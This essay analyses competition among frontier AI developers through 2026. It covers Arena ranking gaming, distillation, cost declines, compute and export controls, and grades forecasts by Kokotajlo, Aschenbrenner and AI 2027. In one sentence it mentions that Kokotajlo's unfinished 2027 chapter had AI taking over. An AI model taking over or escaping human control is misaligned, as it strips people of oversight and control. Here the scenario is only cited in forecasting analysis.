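Arena has a different weakness, because companies can learn what its voters like. Singh and colleagues, in a 2025 analysis that Stanford HAI describes, pointed out that some companies could test several versions of a model on Arena without publishing all the results. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a random error of about 10 points, and publishes the best result, that result will be about 15 points too high on average until new votes correct it. That is more than the gap between first and third place in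 March 2026, which was 9 points. Singh and colleagues also showed that training on data like Arena's improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings in 2025, though Meta disputed this.

All these rankings compare only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so its lead in early 2023 may have been longer than it appeared. Companies in 2026 also have stronger models than the ones they sell, and outsiders can't tell whether those are as closely matched.

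### How many developers are at the frontier?

The number of closely matched developers depends on the cutoff. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, counted four substantial providers of closed models in 2025 and described the open-weight field as far more crowded. In March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of the lead on Arena, which ranks models by votes: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. At least nine were within 100 points, a gap at which voters would still choose the weaker model 36 percent of the time. These also included ByteDance, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

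For late 2026, time is a better measure. If a developer counts as being at the frontier when its best model was no more than a month behind the leader at release, then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google qualify. xAI ranked second on Arena in March but had no model in the Artificial Analysis top ten by December.

At least six developers are within six months of the leader. Raschka's figures put Moonshot and Amazon in that group, Amazon only just. MiniMax belongs there too, because its newest model scored slightly higher than Moonshot's on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta and xAI are probably also within six months. In late October, their best models beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of long office projects, even though Carbon was then first overall.

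## Why has no developer pulled away?

OpenAI lost its clear lead in early 2024, and no company has had one since. Followers have kept up because they use much the same methods, hire from the same pool of researchers, train on one another's outputs (distillation), buy the same chips and earn money long before they catch up with the leaders. Researchers have measured some of these causes, such as the falling cost of matching an old result. They have counted some of the distillation but haven't measured how much it helped. The evidence on staff movement and the example set by rivals' products is limited to individual cases.

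### A shared recipe

Nearly all leading language models are variants of the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer calculates how strongly each word in a passage should affect the interpretation of the others, and it does this for many words in parallel, which suits graphics chips. Because the paper was public, other developers could build their own transformers, as OpenAI did in 2018 with its first GPT model.

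Scaling laws made large models easier to plan. OpenAI published these formulas in 2020 and DeepMind revised them in 2022. They predict how much a model improves as its developer adds parameters, training text and computing power. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. DeepMind's version recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^23 operations. A developer trying to catch up can use the published formulas to avoid some very expensive guesses about model size and training data.

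Companies with a lot of computing power produced these two advances and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with less computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with more. They can, however, replicate methods that others have found.

DeepSeek's reasoning model shows how quickly rivals can catch up. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method, which Stanford HAI describes as needing neither human-labelled data nor a second model to act as critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and fixed rules score each one, for instance by checking the final number. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely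 and those that score below it less likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at reasoning to a correct answer.

In 2011 Yudkowsky expected knowledge to flow mostly towards a leading team that read everyone's papers and kept its own insights private. OpenAI did keep its insight private, but a follower soon published a working method that every other developer could use.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much shared methods contribute to model performance. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and split each one's score on a broad knowledge test into parts due to training compute, release period, developer and everything else. The part due to release period reflects methods that spread across the field. Between early 2023 and late 2024, those methods cut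 the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues also found private advantages. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Some of this advantage may come from distillation rather than private skill, because the paper's measure of a developer's technique includes the use of "teacher models". The advantages mattered most for small models. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent, whoever does the training.

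If that is right, close competition is less surprising, because a rival with enough money can buy computing power but can't easily buy a secret. However, the exact share credited to compute is doubtful because it depends on an outside estimate of the compute used for GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure. If the estimate is too high, the share probably is too. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

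### People who move, and products that prove a point

Published papers leave out much of what makes a large training run succeed, such as which settings fail and how to recover when thousands of chips fall out of sync. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change employers. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and several had founded AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its model ranked first on Arena in 2024. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025.

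These companies began with people who had already built large models. That must have saved time, but nobody has measured how much. A company that can attract experienced researchers usually attracts money and chips as well, so its speed might come from any of the three.

Researchers also seem to move less between the United States and China than within the United States. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese developers have nevertheless remained within months of the frontier, so they must rely more on other ways of catching up.

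Rivals can also learn from a product when its maker doesn't explain how it works. Before the release, a research manager with five promising ideas has to guess which one deserves a hundred million dollars. Afterwards, the manager knows roughly what is possible and whether customers want it. Google and Anthropic both had conversational models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but neither sold one to the public. Both launched products the following March. They already had much of the technology, so ChatGPT probably helped them mainly by providing evidence of demand.

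The release of o1-preview showed that long reasoning greatly improved answers to hard problems. DeepSeek's release four months later fits the idea that a visible success helps rivals choose a direction, but the timing alone can't prove it, because DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all those probabilities. As *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, developers now usually train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

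Training on a rival model's answers can take little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a team can keep the American model's solution to a hard problem and train on it many times.

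Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as illicit distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), from the Washington research group SCSP, adds a later disclosure about Alibaba, which brings the total to at least 44.8 million. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and put a single Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Outsiders have not checked these counts, and they do not measure how much the exchanges improved the developers' own models.

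American officials think distillation has had a very large effect. A 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, calls it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

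The advisory's case against DeepSeek contains inconsistent dates. It lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after that period had ended and eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updates, but it could not have used them to train the original R1, which made the company famous.

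The wider timing also counts against distillation as the main cause. On Epoch AI's index, as SCSP charts it, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew back to about 9 by that November. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges in SCSP's total date from April to June 2026, long after the gap had narrowed. DeepSeek did the most to narrow it but had by far the fewest exchanges of the four companies in that total, about 150,000. However, that figure covers only Claude, and DeepSeek may have drawn more heavily on OpenAI's models. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate home-grown progress from distillation.

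The advisory says the six companies together extracted billions of tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so distilled text can be only a small part of such a model's training data. It could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can teach a skill. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes roughly this view, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. It says a stronger model's outputs give a student model a very good starting point for learning to reason but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

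American companies borrow from Chinese ones too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines began the later training of its own model, Inkling, with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to use strong open-weight models increasingly as teachers, and suggests these models may be easier to distill from. A developer can train on Kimi's output without an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, even if some of Kimi's skills came from their models.

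### What a follower saves by being late

A company pays to train a model before earning anything from it, then pays to run it each time a customer uses it. Both costs fall quickly for a fixed level of ability, but at different rates.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest running cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Work that cost $13 when the leading model could first do it would therefore cost about $1 a year later.

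The price falls fastest just after a company first reaches a given score. The rate of decline starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If it slows evenly in between, the price drops about 37-fold in the first year, from $13 to 35 cents. One likely reason for the fast early drop is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until others reach it too.

Falling prices make it easier for a developer one year behind to enter the market, because it can offer last year's best performance to customers who couldn't afford it then. But they also make it harder for a late entrant to make large profits, because it has to sell at the new price. If the leader charged $13 a task during that year and the follower can charge only $1, the follower needs to sell 13 times as many tasks to earn the same revenue.

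The leader's costs fall as well. In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a science test for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did equally well for four hundredths of a cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the leaders are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good reason not to treat the 13-fold figure as a benefit to followers alone. One of Roodman and Bye's readers also noted that AI companies lose money, so some of the fall in prices may come from investors' subsidies rather than better technology.

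For training, the best-known recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and calculated how much less training compute each level needed as methods improved. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold every year. This figure depends on how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, which they estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The three generations gave very different answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

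The table applies the two central estimates to followers with different delays. Each percentage compares the follower's cost with the leader's cost of first reaching the same capability.

| Follower's delay | Training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 64% | 53% |
| Six months | 41% | 28% |
| One year | 17% | 8% |

A follower may save even more than this on research, because it can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for. The LessWrong essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the compute needed to catch up falls much faster than Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate suggests. One commenter thought 60-fold was too high, but considered the rates of 16- to 26-fold in parts of the data reasonable.

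A follower can't keep pace through better methods alone. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year. A developer whose training compute never grew would gain only about 0.3 points a year from better methods, so each year it would fall another 0.25 points behind the leader, or five to six months of progress. To hold its position, it needs more chips each year, and therefore more money.

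### Money and chips for several companies at once

In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled in 2013, teams earned nothing until one of them won. Real developers have sold products since the early 2020s, and several have had paying customers at the same time. By May 2026 Anthropic was earning about $14 million a year per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Both figures were higher than at any other technology company on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

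AI companies' sales pay for research that a charity or university could hardly afford. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Customers choose different suppliers because some want the model that is best at programming and others want the cheapest one that gives adequate answers. A company can therefore finance its next model without having the best one now.

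Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A company that stopped developing new models would soon be selling a model no better than one people could run at home.

Investors have also backed several competing companies. Microsoft put money into OpenAI, Amazon and Google into Anthropic, and a Chinese hedge fund into DeepSeek. Google therefore owns part of a direct competitor. Hanson had suggested a similar arrangement in 2008, when he wrote that developers who feared losing might buy stakes in one another. An investor who cannot tell which company will lead has good reason to back more than one, and each investment helps keep another competitor in the race. We can only guess how many of today's developers would have failed without such backing.

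Money can buy much of what a new competitor needs. Nvidia sells chips to rival developers, and Google rents its own chips, called TPUs, to Anthropic and others. About 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of those shipped the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. A developer can also rent computing power from a cloud company, so it can train a model without first paying for a whole data centre.

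US export controls keep much of this market closed to Chinese companies, though some get around them. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is only about 8 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI gives as the up-front cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre.

### Forces for concentration

The same figures show why few companies reach the front. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At Anthropic's rate, quarterly spending of $10 billion would reach $40 billion a year later.

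Suppose the leader's training compute also grows fourfold a year. A year ago, the leader used a quarter of the training compute it uses now, and better methods have since cut the requirement by a further factor of six. A follower could therefore match the leader's year-old model with about 4 percent of the leader's current compute. To stay only three months behind, it would need about 45 percent. These numbers are rough because companies also spend heavily on serving customers, and because the sixfold rate is so uncertain that the 4 percent could be anything from 0.5 to 25 percent. Still, they are consistent with a field in which many companies can stay within a year of the leader and only a few within a month or two.

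Mertens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because compute is the dominant factor at the frontier. They think no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute, and that developers without it will probably fall behind.

Leading companies also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. OpenAI left both out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, partly because of competition. Stanford HAI now counts the most capable models among the least transparent. Methods have kept spreading so far, partly because DeepSeek and other open-weight developers still publish theirs, and the secretive companies can read those papers too. If the open-weight developers stopped publishing, followers would depend more on hiring and guesswork.

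Distillation is also getting harder. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In their advisory, the American agencies tell companies to share information about suspicious accounts and, when they suspect distillation, to alter answers subtly to make the copied text less useful. *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that ending distillation completely would be only a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most. Large Chinese technology companies have their own data to use instead, such as ByteDance's videos.

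tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it gets from the United States, which include distilled answers, smuggled chips and the results of espionage. If American sources supply much of the progress, cutting them off would widen the gap, and slower American development would slow China too. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large each part is.

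Chips may be the tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. In November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that these pressures and the crackdown on distillation could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

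Companies with plenty of money and chips have fallen behind too. Meta had both in 2025, and its Llama models had been among the best open-weight ones, but Llama 4 disappointed users that April. In June, Meta paid about $14 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. It also offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. Even so, Meta had not returned to the front by late 2026. SpaceX's AI company, xAI, has not secured a lasting place there either, despite its Colossus 2 data center.

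## Did scenarios written after 2020 describe the field better?

By 2021 OpenAI had published GPT-3, and writers on the future of AI could see that large companies were training large language models. Three scenarios from the next few years describe the developers in some detail. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later worked at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

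None of these scenarios has advanced AI being built in a basement. That deserves only modest credit, because the big companies were already there to see. It was harder to foresee how closely matched the companies would remain, whether governments would take over, and how good the freely downloadable models would be.

### Four companies and a divided internet

Kokotajlo wrote his story one year at a time, imagining 2022, then what would follow in 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected events to depart from it quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

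In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have giant models trained on images as well as text. Google already owned DeepMind, so these four developers had three owners. Kokotajlo didn't rank them or say how many months apart they were. By 2023 in the scenario, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant fraction of Nvidia's chip output, which would leave room for only a handful of developers. The models earn back their cost within about a year because people pay for chatbots, and venture capital flows into start-ups that build products on top of them. Earlier writers had mostly left out rival companies with paying customers years before any of them reaches AGI.

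Two of the four companies Kokotajlo named, OpenAI and Google, are still at the frontier in late 2026. Meta, formerly Facebook, has fallen behind, and his list omits Anthropic, which was brand new when he wrote. He also described several comparable companies, which fits 2024 and later better than the years he was describing. In early 2023, OpenAI was far ahead of Google in Arena's ratings.

Kokotajlo did include one reason why followers might keep up. In his scenario, by 2025 better methods have made it ten times cheaper to train a given model than in 2020, and cheaper computing has cut the cost by another factor of ten, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars costs ten million. If the cost falls evenly over the five years, it drops about 2.5-fold a year, and a developer one year behind would pay about 40 percent of the leader's original cost. Ho and colleagues' central estimate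 is 17 percent from better methods alone, so Kokotajlo identified the right mechanism but probably underestimated its strength.

His scenario for 2026 was wrong in a more interesting way. In it, the internet has split into territories that belong to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Each has its own chatbots, and those outside the Western left's territory are generally less advanced. American religious conservatives build a complete set of their own services, from email to a social network, but they lack money and skilled engineers. Their censorship and propaganda systems run on smaller, older models and are years behind the best. Most small businesses use Google's models instead of trying to compete.

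*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview with Kokotajlo about the story for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier found much of the story frighteningly accurate, but Kokotajlo agreed that its prediction of separate ideological systems had failed. The closest real event he could offer was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, and he noted that plenty of left-wing users had stayed. Musk's AI company, xAI, is a poor match for the story's conservative developers, who lag behind in AI, since it ranked second on Arena in March 2026.

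According to Collier, the companies specialised by customer instead: OpenAI dominated consumer chatbots, while Anthropic competed for businesses and programmers. A Chinese developer also told her that the politics of Chinese models were a crude outer layer over much the same training data everyone used. This is one person's account, but it may explain why separate political territories did not produce very different AI.

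She and Kokotajlo didn't discuss how many developers there would be or how close together they would be, so he didn't grade those parts in his own review. He was too pessimistic about China, placing its developers in the same less advanced group as Russia's. None of the leading developers in 2026 is Russian, but several are Chinese and within months of the most advanced. He also left out companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

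The story ends before takeoff, so it can't be judged on whether one company eventually wins. Kokotajlo later explained that AI took over in his unfinished chapter for 2027, and that he stopped because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write.

### Secrets that were supposed to hold

Aschenbrenner thought the field of 2024 was crowded because researchers had, until a couple of years earlier, published their best methods, so everyone was doing roughly the same thing and newcomers could copy it. He expected this to change because the leading companies had stopped publishing and were running out of useful internet text to train on, a problem he called the data wall. To get past it, they would need new methods, such as having a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Each company would search in private, so one might find a solution while others were stuck.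 In Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he concluded that the companies would diverge and that open-source developers would have "a much harder time competing".

Situational Awareness estimated in *lock down the labs* that if American companies could keep their secrets, the advantage might be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. It also assumed that better methods improved efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, and that computing power for training grew at the same rate. Together these give a tenfold gain each year, so a hundredfold advantage is worth two years. A footnote in *IV. The Project* similarly expected open models to "lag a couple years behind", with "2-3 or so leading players" at the front.

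The second of those guesses was good. With a cutoff of one month, three companies were at the frontier in late 2026.

The first was wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, which appeared three months after the essay, used the kind of secret method Aschenbrenner had in mind, and DeepSeek published a working equivalent four months later. Estimates for late 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and ten months behind the leading models. At Aschenbrenner's own rates of growth, a six-month lag amounts to a factor of about three, not a hundred, and Anthropic's three-week lead over its American rivals amounts to about 14 percent. Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, also have fewer chips than American ones, so secret methods can explain even less of the gap.

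Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be far ahead only if their secrets didn't leak. He expected the most important secrets to reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months unless security improved drastically. He thought theft was probably the most likely way for China to remain competitive. So strong Chinese models in 2026 don't by themselves contradict his forecast.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a detailed review of his predictions, argues that he was right that methods would spread but wrong about how. It argues that DeepSeek caught up by reading papers and working out the rest, which tighter security at American companies would not have prevented. This is convincing for published methods but weaker for Chinese progress as a whole, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of that progress came from distillation or espionage.

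Parts of Aschenbrenner's own reasoning should have made him less confident that secrets would last. He compared AI companies to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. But unlike a trading firm, an AI company sells its model's answers to anyone with an account, including people who want to train a rival model. He also wrote that the essentials of a training recipe would fit into a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers were already skilled enough to use it. A recipe that short is easy to steal, and a capable rival who knows it exists also has a fair chance of finding it independently.

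A public scorecard from mid-2026 graded the claim about open models as wrong. Its maker disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped substantially with the research and drafting, but took responsibility for the grades. One commenter objected that open models were still far behind, and that investors would hardly put so much money into the leading companies if those companies had no lasting advantage. The maker conceded that the margin was not huge and promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

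In a discussion of an earlier evaluation, another reader thought China had no frontier developers, only companies that distilled other people's models. A third replied that Chinese companies looked much more competitive than in 2024, even allowing for distillation.

These objections concern whether the leaders have a valuable advantage. They clearly do, since no open-weight model matches the best closed one. But Aschenbrenner put the lag at a couple of years, and it is actually well under one year.

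### The government project

Aschenbrenner's other large claim about developers was that the US government would be in charge by 2027 or 2028. He predicted this would happen whether or not people liked it. As AI improved, he expected scientists, executives and officials to come to agree that superintelligence was close. Then a frightening demonstration, perhaps of an AI hacking critical systems, would convince Washington that this was a decisive military technology. The mood there would turn sombre in 2026 or 2027. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

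His main reason was that he thought a start-up couldn't protect such a technology from foreign spies and that its chief executive shouldn't command it. He also had in mind the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing the coronavirus to shutting down the country within weeks.

He did not insist on literal nationalisation. The companies might "voluntarily" merge, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing does. This makes the prediction harder to score, because defence contracts alone could look like partial success. A reasonable minimum for counting it as correct is that the government directs the main research of several leading companies as one effort.

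The idea had support beyond Aschenbrenner. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended one for AGI.

In May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that nothing had yet met the minimum. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the leading developers were still competing. President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 used the language of the Manhattan Project, but it mobilised the Energy Department's laboratories to use AI in science. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Claude became the first AI model authorised on classified networks. That contract equals about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on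 computing in a single quarter of 2026, so the department is a customer and does not control the company.

In December 2026, no state openly runs a frontier developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their closest Chinese followers are all companies. A secret state project is possible, but Aschenbrenner's version would be hard to hide because it would take over companies that the whole industry watches.

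The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including the three at the frontier, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Each signatory keeps its own staff, chips and models, so for now the accord leaves the number of developers unchanged. Aschenbrenner could still see it as a step toward a merger, because he had cited similar promises from 2023 as a model for how companies might one day agree to one.

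The mid-2026 scorecard marked this prediction as still open, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls its more negative verdict provisional. It is too early for a final verdict, since Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028. That review counted the loosening of US export controls on chips against him, but the government tightened them again in November 2026.

Even a government project might not be the only builder. The same review points out that states could keep nuclear weapons scarce by controlling uranium and plutonium, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. A merger of the American companies would also leave out the Chinese ones.

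### OpenBrain and its rivals

The leading developer in *AI 2027* is an American company called OpenBrain, invented to avoid singling out a real one. The scenario puts its competitors three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is fictional for the same reason, since DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others all looked strong. Giving OpenBrain a lead was a separate choice. Lifland has explained that it reflected a picture of the field from early 2024, and that changing it would have taken too much rewriting.

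OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research, and by early 2026 it is improving its methods 50 percent faster than it could without AI. Early that year, several rivals match Agent-0, the model OpenBrain was selling in late 2025, and one of the rival models is open-weight. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model. Late in 2026 the rivals seem to be catching up again, and OpenBrain pulls ahead with a version that costs a tenth as much. In January 2027 it has a much stronger model, which it keeps in-house and trains continuously.

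In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit founded by Kokotajlo, checked its predictions for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that the race was closer than it had predicted, with a lead of perhaps zero to two months among the top American companies.

The forecast of OpenBrain's lead was further off than it looks. They also estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, averaged over measures that include test scores, revenue and computing power. At that pace, the scenario's lead of three to nine months would be worth about five to fourteen months. This conversion is rough, but it means that the scenario gave OpenBrain a considerably larger lead in ability than any real company had.

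One reader thought even the revised verdict was too generous. The reader argued that companies had concentrated on different things, so it no longer made sense to say that any of them was in the lead, and that the authors hadn't named the company they thought was ahead. This is a fair criticism of the grading, but it goes a little too far as a description of the field. A buyer or a tester can still rank the companies on a fixed set of tasks, as long as everyone understands that other tasks would give a different order.

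In a separate online exchange, a critic objected to treating the race as one front-runner with followers months behind, and expected researchers changing jobs, published results and espionage to keep the companies close. One of the scenario's authors replied that the race had been closer than expected and attributed this to OpenAI faltering. The author still thought one company would probably lead by a couple of months within a few years, because unusually close races tend to become more ordinary. That reasoning holds only if a clear leader is normal. OpenAI was clearly ahead for about a year after GPT-4, but no company has been since, so by late 2026 the close race had lasted longer than OpenAI's lead.

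Events in the autumn of 2026 further supported the early-2026 estimate of a lead of zero to two months. In December, Anthropic was at least three weeks ahead of OpenAI and Google. But first place on the Artificial Analysis index had passed from Anthropic to Google and back in under a month. The scenario got the length of the lead wrong, and it also kept OpenBrain in front throughout, while the real leader keeps changing.

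*AI 2027* is more accurate about China. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. A chip shortage holds it back, since China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Measurements of the real gap vary widely, but six months is well within their range.

The scenario seems less accurate about how Chinese AI is organised. In it, China's leadership starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies must share what they know, and over the following year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent at a huge new site beside a nuclear power station. In reality, the highest-ranked Chinese model came from ByteDance in March 2026, Moonshot in October and MiniMax in December. This succession of leading companies does not look like the beginning of a merger, though the process in the scenario continues until mid-2027.

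Aschenbrenner was also confident that Washington would act, and thought the Chinese Communist Party would probably have launched a major AI effort by then. In *AI 2027*, China nationalises AI development. The American president considers doing the same in February 2027 but holds off because his advisers warn that it would ruin a productive industry. So far neither government has nationalised AI development.

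### The three side by side

| Feature | *What 2026 looks like* | Situational Awareness | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at the front | Four in 2022, with three owners | Two or three | One, with several rivals close behind | Three within a month |
| Lead | None stated among the four; poorer developers years behind | Open models about two years behind | Three to nine months in the US; China six months behind | At least three weeks; open-weight models two to ten months behind |
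| Type of organisation | Companies | Companies, then a US government project by 2027 or 2028 | Companies; China begins nationalising in 2026 | Companies |
| Secrecy | Products on public sale | Methods guarded, then research at a secure site | Products on sale; strongest model held back from 2027 | Products on sale; leaders' methods mostly secret, stronger models in-house |
| Spread of methods | Falling training costs | Mainly theft | Theft, and open weights within months | Papers, staff, open weights, distillation, perhaps theft |

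The later scenarios look more accurate in the table, but they were also written closer to the events they describe. The forecast of a three-to-nine-month lead concerned late 2025, only about eight months after publication, and the predicted lead was still several times too long. Kokotajlo's 2021 story looked five years ahead, to 2026. He finished it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when it was much less obvious that chatbots would pay for the next round of research. On the type of organisation and the sale of products, it is the most impressive of the three.

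The treatment of open-weight models improved because later writers had a real example to draw on. In 2021 Kokotajlo ignored these models, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner expected them to fade. By the time *AI 2027* came out, DeepSeek had come close to the leading companies with an open-weight model, and the scenario includes an open-weight developer.

When these scenarios gave a gap between developers, it was usually too long, and the government mergers they described have not happened yet. Hanson, writing in 2008 with no language model to look at, was closer on the gap because he doubted that any project would get far ahead.

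## Why was the competitive structure so often misjudged?

Hanson and Yudkowsky looked at the same small field in 2008 and reached opposite conclusions about how many developers would lead it, so a lack of facts can't fully explain why so many writers expected a single builder. A good explanation has to fit what those writers said and show what Hanson, Drexler and Christiano did differently. It is also possible that the warnings about a single builder were reasonable and people acted on them.

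### Extending the present

Yudkowsky explicitly based his argument that improvements would stay with their inventor on the AGI projects of 2008, which were small and had incompatible designs, so this explanation fits his texts well. But he didn't have to assume those conditions would last, since Hanson saw the same variety of designs as a sign that the field was young.

By the end of 2015 the conditions had clearly changed. Fortune (2015) reported that much AI research took place inside Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, or at universities with close commercial ties, and that researchers often shared the work in papers. Two years later, Tegmark published the tale of the Omega Team, who have no rivals, so an outdated picture of the field can't explain every story about a single builder.

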